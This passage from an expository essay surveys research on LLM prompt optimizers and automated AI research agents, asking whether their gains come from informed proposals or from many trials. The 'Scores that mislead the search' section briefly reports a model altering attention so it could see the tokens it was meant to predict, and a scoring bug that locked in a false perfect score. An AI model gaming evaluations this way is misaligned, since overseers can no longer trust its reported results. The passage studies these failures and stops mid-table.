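Written feedback differs most from a gradient in how comments on the same prompt are combined. TextGrad joins the comments from several questions end to end. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025), which uses a similar method, describes the feedback as following from the chain rule and accumulating in this way. But if the feedback on one question is to shorten answers and the feedback on another is to show more working, joining the two comments doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so that is left to the model that rewrites the prompt.

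*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) identifies another problem. In TextGrad's formula, the criticism of one input to a step doesn't depend on the step's other inputs, whereas a slope usually does. If a step multiplies a by b, the slope for a is b, so whether raising a will raise or lower the result depends on b.

Written criticism can recommend a large change, such as replacing an algorithm, which a gradient can't do because it only describes the effects of small changes. So criticism may be useful even if it is nothing like a gradient.

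### Training on the wrong answers

In practice, criticism might still behave like a gradient most of the time. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this after spending a lot of effort on experiments that took the metaphor for granted. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run made ten updates to a prompt, using three training questions per update. Their main tests were:

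- **Removing the chain.** They replaced the separate rounds of criticism with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did significantly better only on the lying puzzles.
- **Giving wrong answers.** They told the model that incorrect answers to the training questions were correct. Accuracy on new questions didn't fall significantly on any task.
- **Giving no answers.** Accuracy fell significantly only on the lying puzzles.
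- **Training for longer.** They made 100 updates on the same 30 questions. Gradient descent would be expected to fit those questions ever more closely, but accuracy on them was about the same after 100 updates as after ten. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the model didn't learn them either.

The evidence from the wrong answers is weaker than it looks, because a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. With 30 runs per version, Melcer and colleagues had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in each comparison. For the versions that tested new prompts before accepting them, they had only five runs and a 12% chance. They also tested only one model and note that earlier work with older models found steady improvement over many updates. Still, it would be strange for a procedure that resembles gradient descent to show so little sign of learning from its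 training answers.

Melcer and colleagues suspect that most of the improvement comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. A model can detect that answers are hitting the limit even when the solutions it was given are wrong. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any data raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, which supports their view. But feedback from actual runs did better on the arithmetic and the lying puzzles.

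They also traced one very successful edit to its source. In a puzzle about three people, the model answered "unknown" for all of them. The feedback, written by a language model acting as critic, was that all three were telling the truth. This was false, since nobody could determine the status of one of them. The next round of criticism was that the model had given up too easily and that these puzzles always have definite answers. The resulting edit was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

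The edit raised the score because the model is usually wrong when it answers "unknown", although that answer is occasionally right. When the feedback contained the true answers, the prompts tended to give more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first, but the model often gave up anyway and scored lower. The false criticism had led to a useful change, and only testing could show that the change was useful.

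Melcer and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on these puzzles to see why testing helped. Results were significantly better when the system generated five new prompts per update and kept the best one, if it beat the current prompt, than when it accepted every edit untested. Generating only one prompt and rejecting it if it didn't improve the score had no detectable benefit. This suggests that testing helped mainly by giving the system more chances to find a good prompt, as in the earlier arithmetic on the best of N ideas.

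### Experiments with and without feedback

Studies of program search disagree about whether written feedback helps. Gideoni and colleagues, who found simple sampling competitive with evolution, call written feedback "evidently important" for Kaggle's machine learning competitions. Beck and colleagues, who got their best results by repeatedly editing the best program so far, found that feedback didn't help on a mathematical problem.

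Gideoni and colleagues inferred that feedback was important without comparing versions with and without it. Their evidence was that some first drafts crashed over details missing from the competition descriptions, such as a category with too few examples for the training code. Error messages help a lot in such cases. Suppose a working program depends on five such details, and the model guesses each one correctly half the time. Independent attempts would need 32 programs on average to get all five right. If each crash reveals one wrong guess and the model corrects it, the average is only 3.5. This shows that feedback helps to get a program running, but not that it points towards a better one.

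Beck and colleagues ran a direct comparison, but only on the Erdős problem and with one model of 24 billion weights. They added the output of the best program so far to the next prompt. That program had already passed the test, so the model didn't see the errors from failed attempts. The model could also already read the code that checked the answers. The output probably contained little that the model could use, though a stronger model might have used more of it.

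*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment. It compares two versions of a system of language-model agents. In one, the agents can write and run their own experiments on a program before submitting it for an official score. In the other, they can't run experiments but keep everything else, including their conversation history and the official results.

The experiments tested three models on two tasks, with five runs per version and 90 submissions per run. In bin packing, the program places items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, without knowing which items will come next. The score is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a theoretical minimum. In job-shop scheduling, the program decides which job each machine should do next, and the score is the average lateness relative to a published rule. Lower scores are better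 on both tasks.

| Task and model | With experiments | Without | Cost with | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42% | 5.54% | $1.08 | $0.42 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46% | 6.30% | $4.48 | $0.56 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70% | 5.98% | $3.69 | $0.34 |
| Job shop, DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.970 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| Job shop, GLM | 0.847 | 0.928 | $1.47 | $0.14 |
| Job shop, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.981 | $1.72 | $0.13 |

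Every difference in quality is statistically significant except the one for GLM on job-shop scheduling. Agents with and without experiments both received error messages from failed submissions, so the experiments helped beyond what those messages provided. The experiments were also expensive. At equal cost, the experimenting agents still did better on bin packing, but on job-shop scheduling they caught up only after spending about as much as a complete run without experiments, or more.

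On a third task, the agents had to recover 12 scientific equations from data. With experiments they recovered the structure of 11, and without them 6, at about twice the total cost. Peng and colleagues ran each version only once per equation. They also mention similar results for other systems. For example, removing a data-analysis tool from SR-Scientist reduced the share of problems it fitted closely from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and by less with two others.

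### Diagnosis and extra trials

One of the bin-packing agents looked for the cause of the wasted space before it changed anything. The bins hold 150 units and the items range from 20 to 100. The starting rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where this rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste.

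The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units left would eventually waste. When L is below 20, all of it goes to waste, so U(L) = L. When L is well above 20, U(L) is only about 7 to 11. Its new rule puts an item of size s in the bin with the highest value of

U(L) − U(L − s)

Suppose an item of size 30 could go into a bin with 45 units left or one with 75. The old rule puts the item in the first bin, leaving 15 units that nothing can fill. If U(45) and U(75) are both 9, the new rule scores the first bin 9 − 15 = −6 and the second 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes in the second. After some tuning on the agent's own sequences, the new rule reduced the excess on the official test from 6.55% to 5.39% at the first submission.

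The agent had found a cause and designed a change to fix it, which is a very clear example of an informed step. But the agent also tuned 13 numbers in its estimate of U by trying changes on its own sequences, and the count of official submissions doesn't include those trials.

A case from the equations task relied even more on extra trials. The true equation was

growth rate = P × (a + bP + c × sin(ωt))

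where P is the population and t is time. The standard fitting routine kept settling on the wrong value of ω, with an error almost as bad as guessing the average every time. The agents solved this by scanning many values of ω and fitting the other constants for each one. By Simonton's account, a scan like this is still a blind search over ω, although it takes knowledge to realise that ω is the number to scan. One of the agents without experiments searched for ω too, but had to submit each guess officially. It started at its 54th submission and got close enough at its 107th. Two of the three experimenting agents got the exact structure at their first submission, and the third at its second.

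These cases suggest that feedback helps when it contains something the model needs and can't work out for itself, which may explain why the studies disagree. On Kaggle, error messages revealed facts about the data that the model was missing. On the Erdős problem, the model already had the full problem and the checking code, and it saw output only from a program that worked. In bin packing, the model also had a full description, but it had to run something to find out where the waste came from, and it could choose what to measure. The studies also used different models, so the tasks may not explain all of the disagreement.

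The experiments also depended on a quick and faithful substitute for the official test. Peng and colleagues told the agents exactly how the items were generated and, in the equations task, gave them the training data. An agent that improves training methods might use small training runs in place of six-hour ones, but the small runs would have to rank its ideas in roughly the right order. In architecture search, shared weights were meant to be such a shortcut, but the rankings they produced were sometimes no better than chance.

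## How automated research agents improve AI systems

Research agents choose an idea, write the training code, run it, read the result and choose again, with little human help. If they take informed steps, four observations should help to show it:

1. What share of the trials improve the score?
2. Is that share higher than random changes would achieve?
3. Do the results of earlier trials lead to better proposals?
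4. Do later gains build on earlier ones?

The first number, the success rate, means little by itself. On a smooth slope, a small enough random change helps about half the time, so a blind search can have an excellent success rate while making little progress. A good researcher who attempts something ambitious may fail nine times out of ten. The second question therefore matters more, and answering it requires the comparison with random working changes described earlier. The third requires running the same agent with its earlier results hidden. The fourth requires comparing one long search with many fresh starts that use the same total number of trials. Even if the long search does better, that wouldn't show that the proposals are informed, since evolution accumulates gains too.

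### Changing the search policy

Many studies of research agents use MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets the data and a task description, and earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) divides a research agent into operators and a search policy. The operators are instructions that prompt the language model for a new program, such as instructions to write a first draft, repair a program that crashed, or improve one that runs. The search policy determines which existing program to work on next. AIDE, the Kaggle system that Gideoni and colleagues compared with simple sampling, has a greedy policy, meaning it tries to improve the program with the best score so far.

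Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators and tried two policies more elaborate than its own, an evolutionary algorithm and Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its trials between programs that have scored well and programs that it has rarely tried to extend. They concluded that the operators, not the policy, were limiting the agent's performance. With better operators, their best agent won medals in 47.7% of its attempts at 22 of the competitions, compared with 39.6% before. The developers measured these results themselves.

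In a later experiment with the new operators, some of the same researchers measured a medal rate of 45.5% for the greedy policy and 47.0% for tree search (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*). The small difference suggests that the policy mattered little. The new operators show the model its other drafts, ask for a simple idea first and more complex ones later, and tell it to vary its approach. This advice, all written by people, may have led to better ideas or to more programs that ran within the 24-hour limit, and the medal rates don't separate the two effects.

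The software around the agent can matter as much as either part. Toledo and colleagues also rebuilt AIDE in their own environment, which raised its medal rate 10.7 percentage points above the published figure.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) removed that kind of difference by giving six agents the same code editor, the same system for running experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.4. Each of its 18 tasks starts from working research code in an area such as privacy, fairness or continual learning, and the agent has 100 trials to improve it. The score is the improvement on held-out data as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.1. Each agent attempted every task three times.

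| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement | Trials until first gain | Trials with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 16.5 | 73% |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score rises | 0.192 | 9.2 | 82% |
| AIDE | Improves the best program, repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 10.6 | 89% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations | 0.151 | 15.1 | 83% |
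| AI Scientist v1 | Pursues a batch of ideas separately | 0.132 | 12.8 | 77% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 15.6 | 79% |

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch, a program that lets AI agents experiment with the training of a small language model. Zou and colleagues applied its strategy to their own tasks. It is about the simplest strategy that accumulates gains, yet it performed about as well as the most complicated one on the list.

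The two systems tied overall, but their scores differed widely on some tasks. Autoresearch had the higher average on nine tasks, AI Scientist v2 had the higher average on eight, and they tied on one. Autoresearch scored 0.575 on a privacy task, where AI Scientist v2 scored 0.482, but only 0.003 on a task about learning from unlabelled images, where AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113. Four tasks supply about two thirds of autoresearch's total, so a different choice of tasks could easily have changed the ranking.

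For fairness, the comparison excluded some of the agents' own tools, which may have hurt the more elaborate agents most. Its results are still consistent with the program search experiments, where keeping the best program helped and the refinements mostly didn't.

### How often a trial helps

Zou and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how common improvements are. If many small changes to the code raise the score, a greedy agent finds them one after another. If very few do, the greedy agent gets stuck, because it discards every change that doesn't immediately raise the score, including those that might have led to later improvements. Autoresearch ranked first on the tasks where improvements were common and sixth on the rest.

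To test this, they built an agent that starts out exactly like autoresearch. When its score hasn't risen for a set number of trials, it branches out from several of its best programs so far. The new agent averaged 0.208, higher than the other six. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers divided the tasks into the two groups after the fact and tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from.

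The results give a rough answer to the first of the four questions. Autoresearch took an average of 9.2 trials to first beat the starting code. If every trial had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 11%, counting crashes as failures. For AI Scientist v2, it would be about 6%. These estimates are crude because the chance must differ a lot between tasks and the averages leave out runs that never improved.

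Zou and colleagues didn't include an agent that makes random working changes, so it is hard to say whether 11% is impressive. How often changes help depends on what proposes them as well as on the task. GPT-5.4 may often find improvements in a training script where random edits almost never help, or it may do no better than changing numbers at random.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, provide more evidence about the typical proposal. Their two problems are also closer to a frontier laboratory's work, because both are about training language models:

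- In the post-training problem, the aim is to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion weights in a fixed amount of time. The starting method is GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA's developers used for comparison, and it reaches 48.0% accuracy.
- In the pre-training problem, the aim is to train a model with 124 million weights on web text for 25 minutes and get the lowest loss. The starting code reaches 3.255.

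A language model writes ideas in plain English, and an automated system turns each one into code changes and runs the experiment. Si and colleagues ran ten rounds of search with each of three models, for a total of 500 ideas per model on post-training and 800 on pre-training. They had a language model sort the ideas into changes to settings, which need no new code, and changes to the algorithm.

| Source of ideas | Average accuracy | Best accuracy | Average loss | Best loss |
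|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | – | 3.255 | – |
| GPT-5, settings | 45.0% | 50.2% | 3.254 | 3.195 |
| GPT-5, algorithms | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, settings | 48.4% | 69.4% | 3.251 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, algorithms | 45.0% | 67.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, settings | 44.4% | 50.4% | 3.329 | 3.147 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, algorithms | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

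In nine of the twelve averages, the ideas did worse than the starting code, and in the other three they did slightly better, even though most of the ideas came from later rounds, when the models had information about what had already worked. The averages don't show what share of the ideas helped, because a few very bad training runs can raise the average loss a lot.

On pre-training, GPT-5's and Opus's new algorithms did worse on average than their changes to settings, but the best of the new algorithms did better. This pattern is expected when ideas vary widely in quality and only the best one counts. It is equally compatible with informed proposals and blind ones.

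Other evidence suggests that the proposals contain knowledge. Several closely resembled papers from the previous three months, though the models couldn't look anything up. Opus, for instance, proposed mixing the previous two or three tokens into each position before every attention layer, much as a recent paper on language-model architecture had done. A blind generator would almost never produce such a proposal. The resemblance shows that the models know what kinds of ideas researchers try, but many of those ideas don't work.

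### What agents learn from earlier trials

Si and colleagues tested whether earlier results help. Their search starts with a batch of new ideas. In the second batch, half of the ideas are variants that combine earlier successes. For the other half, the model sees a random sample of past ideas and has to propose something different. The share of variants then rises from batch to batch. For comparison, they had GPT-5 generate up to 240 ideas for the pre-training problem without seeing any results. The two methods did about equally well in the first batch of 80, when neither had results to use. From the second batch on, the search was clearly ahead.

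This answers the third question fairly well, for one model and one problem. It doesn't show that GPT-5 understood why some ideas had worked. The search also built on its successes, which would help even if it generated new ideas blindly. To separate that benefit from any benefit of understanding, someone would have to build on the same successful ideas while withholding the scores and explanations from GPT-5, or replace its variants with random ones.

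Of the three models, only Opus kept improving. It reached its lowest loss in the last round by combining several architectural changes, tuned settings and an average of weights from different points in training. GPT-5 and Sonnet stopped improving early. On the mathematics problem, Sonnet found that a simpler training objective beat the standard one, tuned its settings, and reached 69.4% in the third round. The remaining 350 ideas did not beat that score.

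Sonnet's result is about as good as that of the best student in a Stanford course, who reached 68.8% on the same problem. Its lead of 0.6 points shouldn't count for much, because its figure is the highest of 500 validation scores and probably includes some luck. On pre-training, the agents were far behind people. Opus's recipe reached a loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the starting code and 2.1 minutes for the human record in a public contest. The comparison with the record is uneven, since Opus had 800 ideas and was trying to lower the loss in 25 minutes, not to set a speed record. But it does show that many improvements were still available when GPT-5 and Sonnet stopped finding them.

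A model can also learn from results through changes to its weights. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 30 billion weights to propose better ideas. The reward was each idea's score, or zero if the idea failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round did not improve.

In the pre-training problem, 51 of 128 ideas at the start were one of two simple changes: swapping one normalisation layer for another, or averaging the weights from different points in training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model had learned which ideas reliably run and get a score, and had mostly stopped proposing anything else. Its thinking also got shorter, apparently because longer thinking tended to produce complicated ideas that failed to run.

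*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results from the same kind of training. In its system, one model suggests ideas when called by a second model that writes the code. Reinforcement learning gave a small idea generator with 8 billion weights a relative improvement of 11.5% over the same model with only a prompt. This needn't contradict Si and colleagues, because training can raise the typical score without improving the best ideas.

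### More trials or better proposals

The most useful experiment for separating the causes of an agent's success comes from a system called AIRA2. In Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, up to eight language-model agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor, and share a population of programs. Whenever an agent is free, the system gives it a parent program to improve, or sometimes two to combine. If the population has N programs, the chance of choosing the one ranked r is proportional to

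(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

with T = 0.2. In a population of ten, the best program is the parent 45% of the time and the second best 27%. The agent can run its own small experiments before it submits a new program for scoring.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on 30 Kaggle competitions. The figures, again the developers' own, are percentile ranks among the human entrants, so 100 would mean first place in every competition.

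| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four processors instead of eight | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight processors, no shared population | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| No experiments before submitting | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

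All the rows below the second also use Gemini 3.0 Pro. Most of the figures have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

The version without a shared population is the control for the fourth question. Its eight agents start every attempt from scratch, with no memory of earlier ones, and the system keeps the best program at the end. After 72 hours, it performed about as well as the version with one processor and a population to build on, despite running roughly eight times as many experiments.

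More trials did help when agents could build on each other's work. Results rose from 63.5 with one processor to 76.0 with eight, though four did as well as eight by the end. Parallel work was also better than the same amount of work in sequence. Eight processors reached 59.9 after three hours, or 24 hours of processor time, while one processor reached 56.8 after 24 hours. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 hours of processor time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a broad population keeps the search from settling on a mediocre program.

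Between three and 72 hours, the stronger model's lead over the weaker one shrinks from 11.8 points to 7.1, while the shared population's lead over fresh starts grows from 5.2 to 10.8. This makes sense if the model's knowledge provides a good start and later progress depends more on accumulated gains. However, the standard errors are too large to be sure of the trend, and the stronger model has less room left to improve, which could also explain why its lead shrinks.

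Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the Gemini 3.0 results that predicts the percentile rank P from the number of agents N and the hours t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 78.0 for eight agents after three days, close to the measured 76.0, and 83.6 after 30 days. Gemini 3.1 reached 83.1 in three days. Taken at face value, replacing the model had about the same effect as running the search ten times as long. Nobody has run the 30-day search, and the formula may well fail that far from the data. Still, the comparison suggests that better proposals can replace a very large number of trials, as did the earlier arithmetic on the best of N ideas.

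However, a better model can improve an agent's results by writing better code, even if its ideas are no better. *MARS* (2026) tests the agent by Toledo and colleagues with two models. The agent won medals in 20.0% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The share of attempts that ended in a valid submission also rose, from 82.2% to 97.8%. If the newer model had only produced more valid submissions of the same quality, its medal rate would have been about 23.8%. So roughly a third of the gain may come from more valid submissions, and the rest from better ones. The improvement in quality may itself be due as much to careful programming as to the choice of idea.

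Agents can also improve a proposal by experimenting before they submit it. The benefit of this option fell from 5.5 points at three hours to 2.3 points at 72 hours. Agents without it could still see the output and error messages of earlier programs, and they largely caught up after enough official trials.

### Variety as insurance

If agents knew which ideas would work, they would have little reason to try many different ones. Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied how much variety helps, using about 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench by six language models in two kinds of agent. For each agent they looked at the first five ideas in each attempt and recorded which type of model it planned to train, such as a decision-tree method or a transformer. They measured the variety of these choices by their entropy:

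H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of ideas that use a given type. An agent that used eight types equally often would have an entropy of 3, and one that used sixteen equally often would have an entropy of 4.

Agents whose ideas had higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This correlation alone is weak evidence that varied ideas help, because the six models fall into two clusters. The three stronger models had more varied ideas and won more medals, but they may have won them for other reasons.

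In an experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues took two versions of an agent based on the model DeepSeek R1, removed the prompts that encourage variety, and told the agent to propose similar ideas. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for the greedy version and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the tree-search version.

The researchers estimate that about half of this drop came from two of the 22 competitions, both of which involved converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying and failing to get a language model called T5 to finish in time, and often submitted nothing. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on.

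Fine-tuning T5 is a sensible idea for such a task, and an expert might well suggest it, but the agent's mistake was to choose an idea it couldn't implement. Variety protected against that mistake by making it more likely that the agent would try something it could implement. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as models get better at coding, though they think variety will still be useful for exploring. Removing the prompts may have changed more than variety, since it also removed the request for simple ideas first and complex ones later.

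Zou and colleagues found no such benefit. Across their 324 runs, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). Runs did slightly better if they moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions. This is easier to reconcile with the MLE-bench result if variety helps mainly by guarding against programs that don't run. On MLE-bench the agent has to write all the code itself, whereas in *FML-bench* it starts from code that already works.

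*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) also suggests that it matters whether an agent can carry out an idea. It introduces CAR, an agent that develops a research proposal over several rounds. The same experiment agent carries out the proposals from every method, so differences in coding skill can't explain the results. CAR won more pairwise comparisons than any other AI method on both benchmarks, one of which was a smaller version of *FML-bench*. Its ideas weren't significantly more novel than those of an earlier idea generator, but they scored higher for feasibility. This is evidence that some proposers are better informed than others before any trial, though perhaps mostly about what is practical.

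### Scores that mislead the search

Toledo and colleagues found that their agents often failed to submit their best program. The agents must choose a program by its validation score, measured on data set aside from the training set. If they could have chosen by test score instead, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher, a larger gain than the new operators and search policy produced together. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the agents had found programs that suited the validation data but did less well on other data.

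Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a different explanation. In earlier agents, each program split the data in its own way and reported its own score, so a program could beat another just by drawing easier examples. In AIRA2, a separate system scores every program on the same hidden examples. When they restored the old scoring method, the percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, while the full system's rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0. After 72 hours, no other change in the table had lowered the rank as much, not even removing seven of the eight processors.

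They then tested for overfitting by choosing the final program with a fresh set of examples. This should have helped if the agents had been fitting their programs to the hidden examples that guided the search, but it made hardly any difference. The agents had apparently been keeping programs that scored well by luck, much as earlier architecture search systems had kept the wrong designs because their rankings were noisy.

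Flawed evaluation sometimes caused worse problems than luck did. In one case, a bug in an agent's scoring code gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, and after that no correctly scored program could replace the faulty one. While Si and colleagues were building their pre-training problem, a model several times changed the attention mechanism in a way that gave the network access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. They had to rewrite the test so that it revealed only one token at a time.

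## Whether models can judge research ideas before testing them

An agent that improves a program may owe its success to good ideas, careful coding or a large number of trials, and the studies of research agents only partly separate these causes. A more direct test of a model's judgment is to show it some ideas without their results, ask which will work best, and check its answers. Selection can't help the model here, because it doesn't get to try the ideas and keep the best. If its answers are no better than chance, it has to test its ideas to find out which are good, as an evolutionary algorithm does.

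A model could fail this kind of test without being completely blind. Its knowledge might still make most of its ideas sensible, which would raise their average quality, even if it couldn't identify the best one.

### Agreement with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody carried out the proposals. A model's choice counted as correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference.

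Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. On these fairly clear cases, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

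The best of 19 models, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others all scored within the range that chance could explain. Even the 60% is weak evidence, because if the 19 models' preferences were unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the highest score would still be about 60% on average. Better evidence of some ability is that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time.

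The models' answers also depended on things that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test included only 18 pairs.

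The most serious limitation is that the researchers' preferences may be wrong. Other tests that Baig and colleagues mention have a similar problem. They measure research taste by how quickly papers gather citations, which depends on fashion and on who wrote the paper as well as on whether the idea worked.

### Predicting published results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead. They took pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, summarised each method without its results, and asked language models which had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. With a program that searched for relevant earlier papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time, which rose to 77%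 after fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs.

Wen and colleagues misleadingly describe the 52% as no better than random guessing. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so flipping a coin each time would score 25%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gives the same figure for chance on a test with the same rule. GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to judge the ideas before the fine-tuning but answered inconsistently.

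For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language research, with five people on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance, while the fine-tuned system was right on 29. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27. The sample is small, but a model that perfectly copied the majority's preferences would also have scored only 22, which shows why agreement with experts is a poor substitute for results.

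The fine-tuned system could have scored well by picking the newer method, since papers usually report that the new method beat the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and a baseline, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

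Mule and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to 77%, while GPT-5 scored 61% without fine-tuning. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best fine-tuned version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. That version also did best on the test set from Wen and colleagues, with 67%. But its explanations had often become brief claims, such as that one idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates. The model had learned something that transfers to new ideas, but it may have learned more about which methods tend to win than about why they win.

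### Forecasting small changes to code

Research agents usually have to choose between changes to a program, not between finished methods from papers. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. The better model picked the better-performing program 61.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Always picking the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. In a separate comparison, the model scored 56.7% from the code and task description alone and 61.3% with a written report on the data. A report on the wrong data didn't help, so the model was making some use of how well each program suited the data.

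Newer models do better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, of which 269 had usable results. Five models then predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the score change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual score changes. Kimi K3 had the lowest correlation, 0.36.

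To get a range of results, they asked for half the ideas to improve the score and half to make it worse. The bad ideas had to be plausible, with no deliberate bugs or absurd settings. This tests blindness directly, because a blind proposer would raise the score equally often whether it was trying to raise or lower it.

| Proposer | Score rose when asked to improve it | Score rose when asked to worsen it |
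|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

All three models could direct their changes toward better results, and Fable 5.1 did this very well. Random working changes would probably fall somewhere between the two columns, but nobody included them. The starting programs were only about average for each competition, so there were plenty of easy improvements to make.

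The models also made some confident mistakes. GPT-6 Astra proposed increasing a penalty on large weights tenfold in a program that identifies dog breeds, though it expected the change to do harm. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a large drop in performance, but the change helped considerably.

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 by Bansal and colleagues' figures, so its predictions were slightly too bold. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of large changes. For an actual gain of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information makes cautious predictions and so misses part of the largest gains, which is why it is more useful to start from the predictions than from the actual gains.

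The correlation of 0.70 probably overstates how well the model would judge real proposals. Half of the ideas were meant to fail, and telling those from good ideas is easier than ranking serious attempts. The competitions are also public, so the model's training data may include descriptions of what worked in them. On the other hand, each change was tested only once, and random variation in the results lowers the correlation that even a perfect forecaster could reach.

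### From ranking accuracy to saved experiments

A modest ability to rank ideas can save many experiments. Suppose a judge gives each idea a score, and that scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. The judge ranks two random ideas correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their quality. The probability of this is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives r = sin(π(p − 0.5))

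An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation r of 0.31, and 77% to 0.75. The top-rated idea is on average r times as far above the mean as the best idea. The best of 100 ideas is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier table. The last column below shows the result of testing only the ten top-rated ideas and keeping the best of them, assuming the tests have no noise.

| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation | Top-rated of 100, no tests | Best of the top-rated ten, after ten tests |
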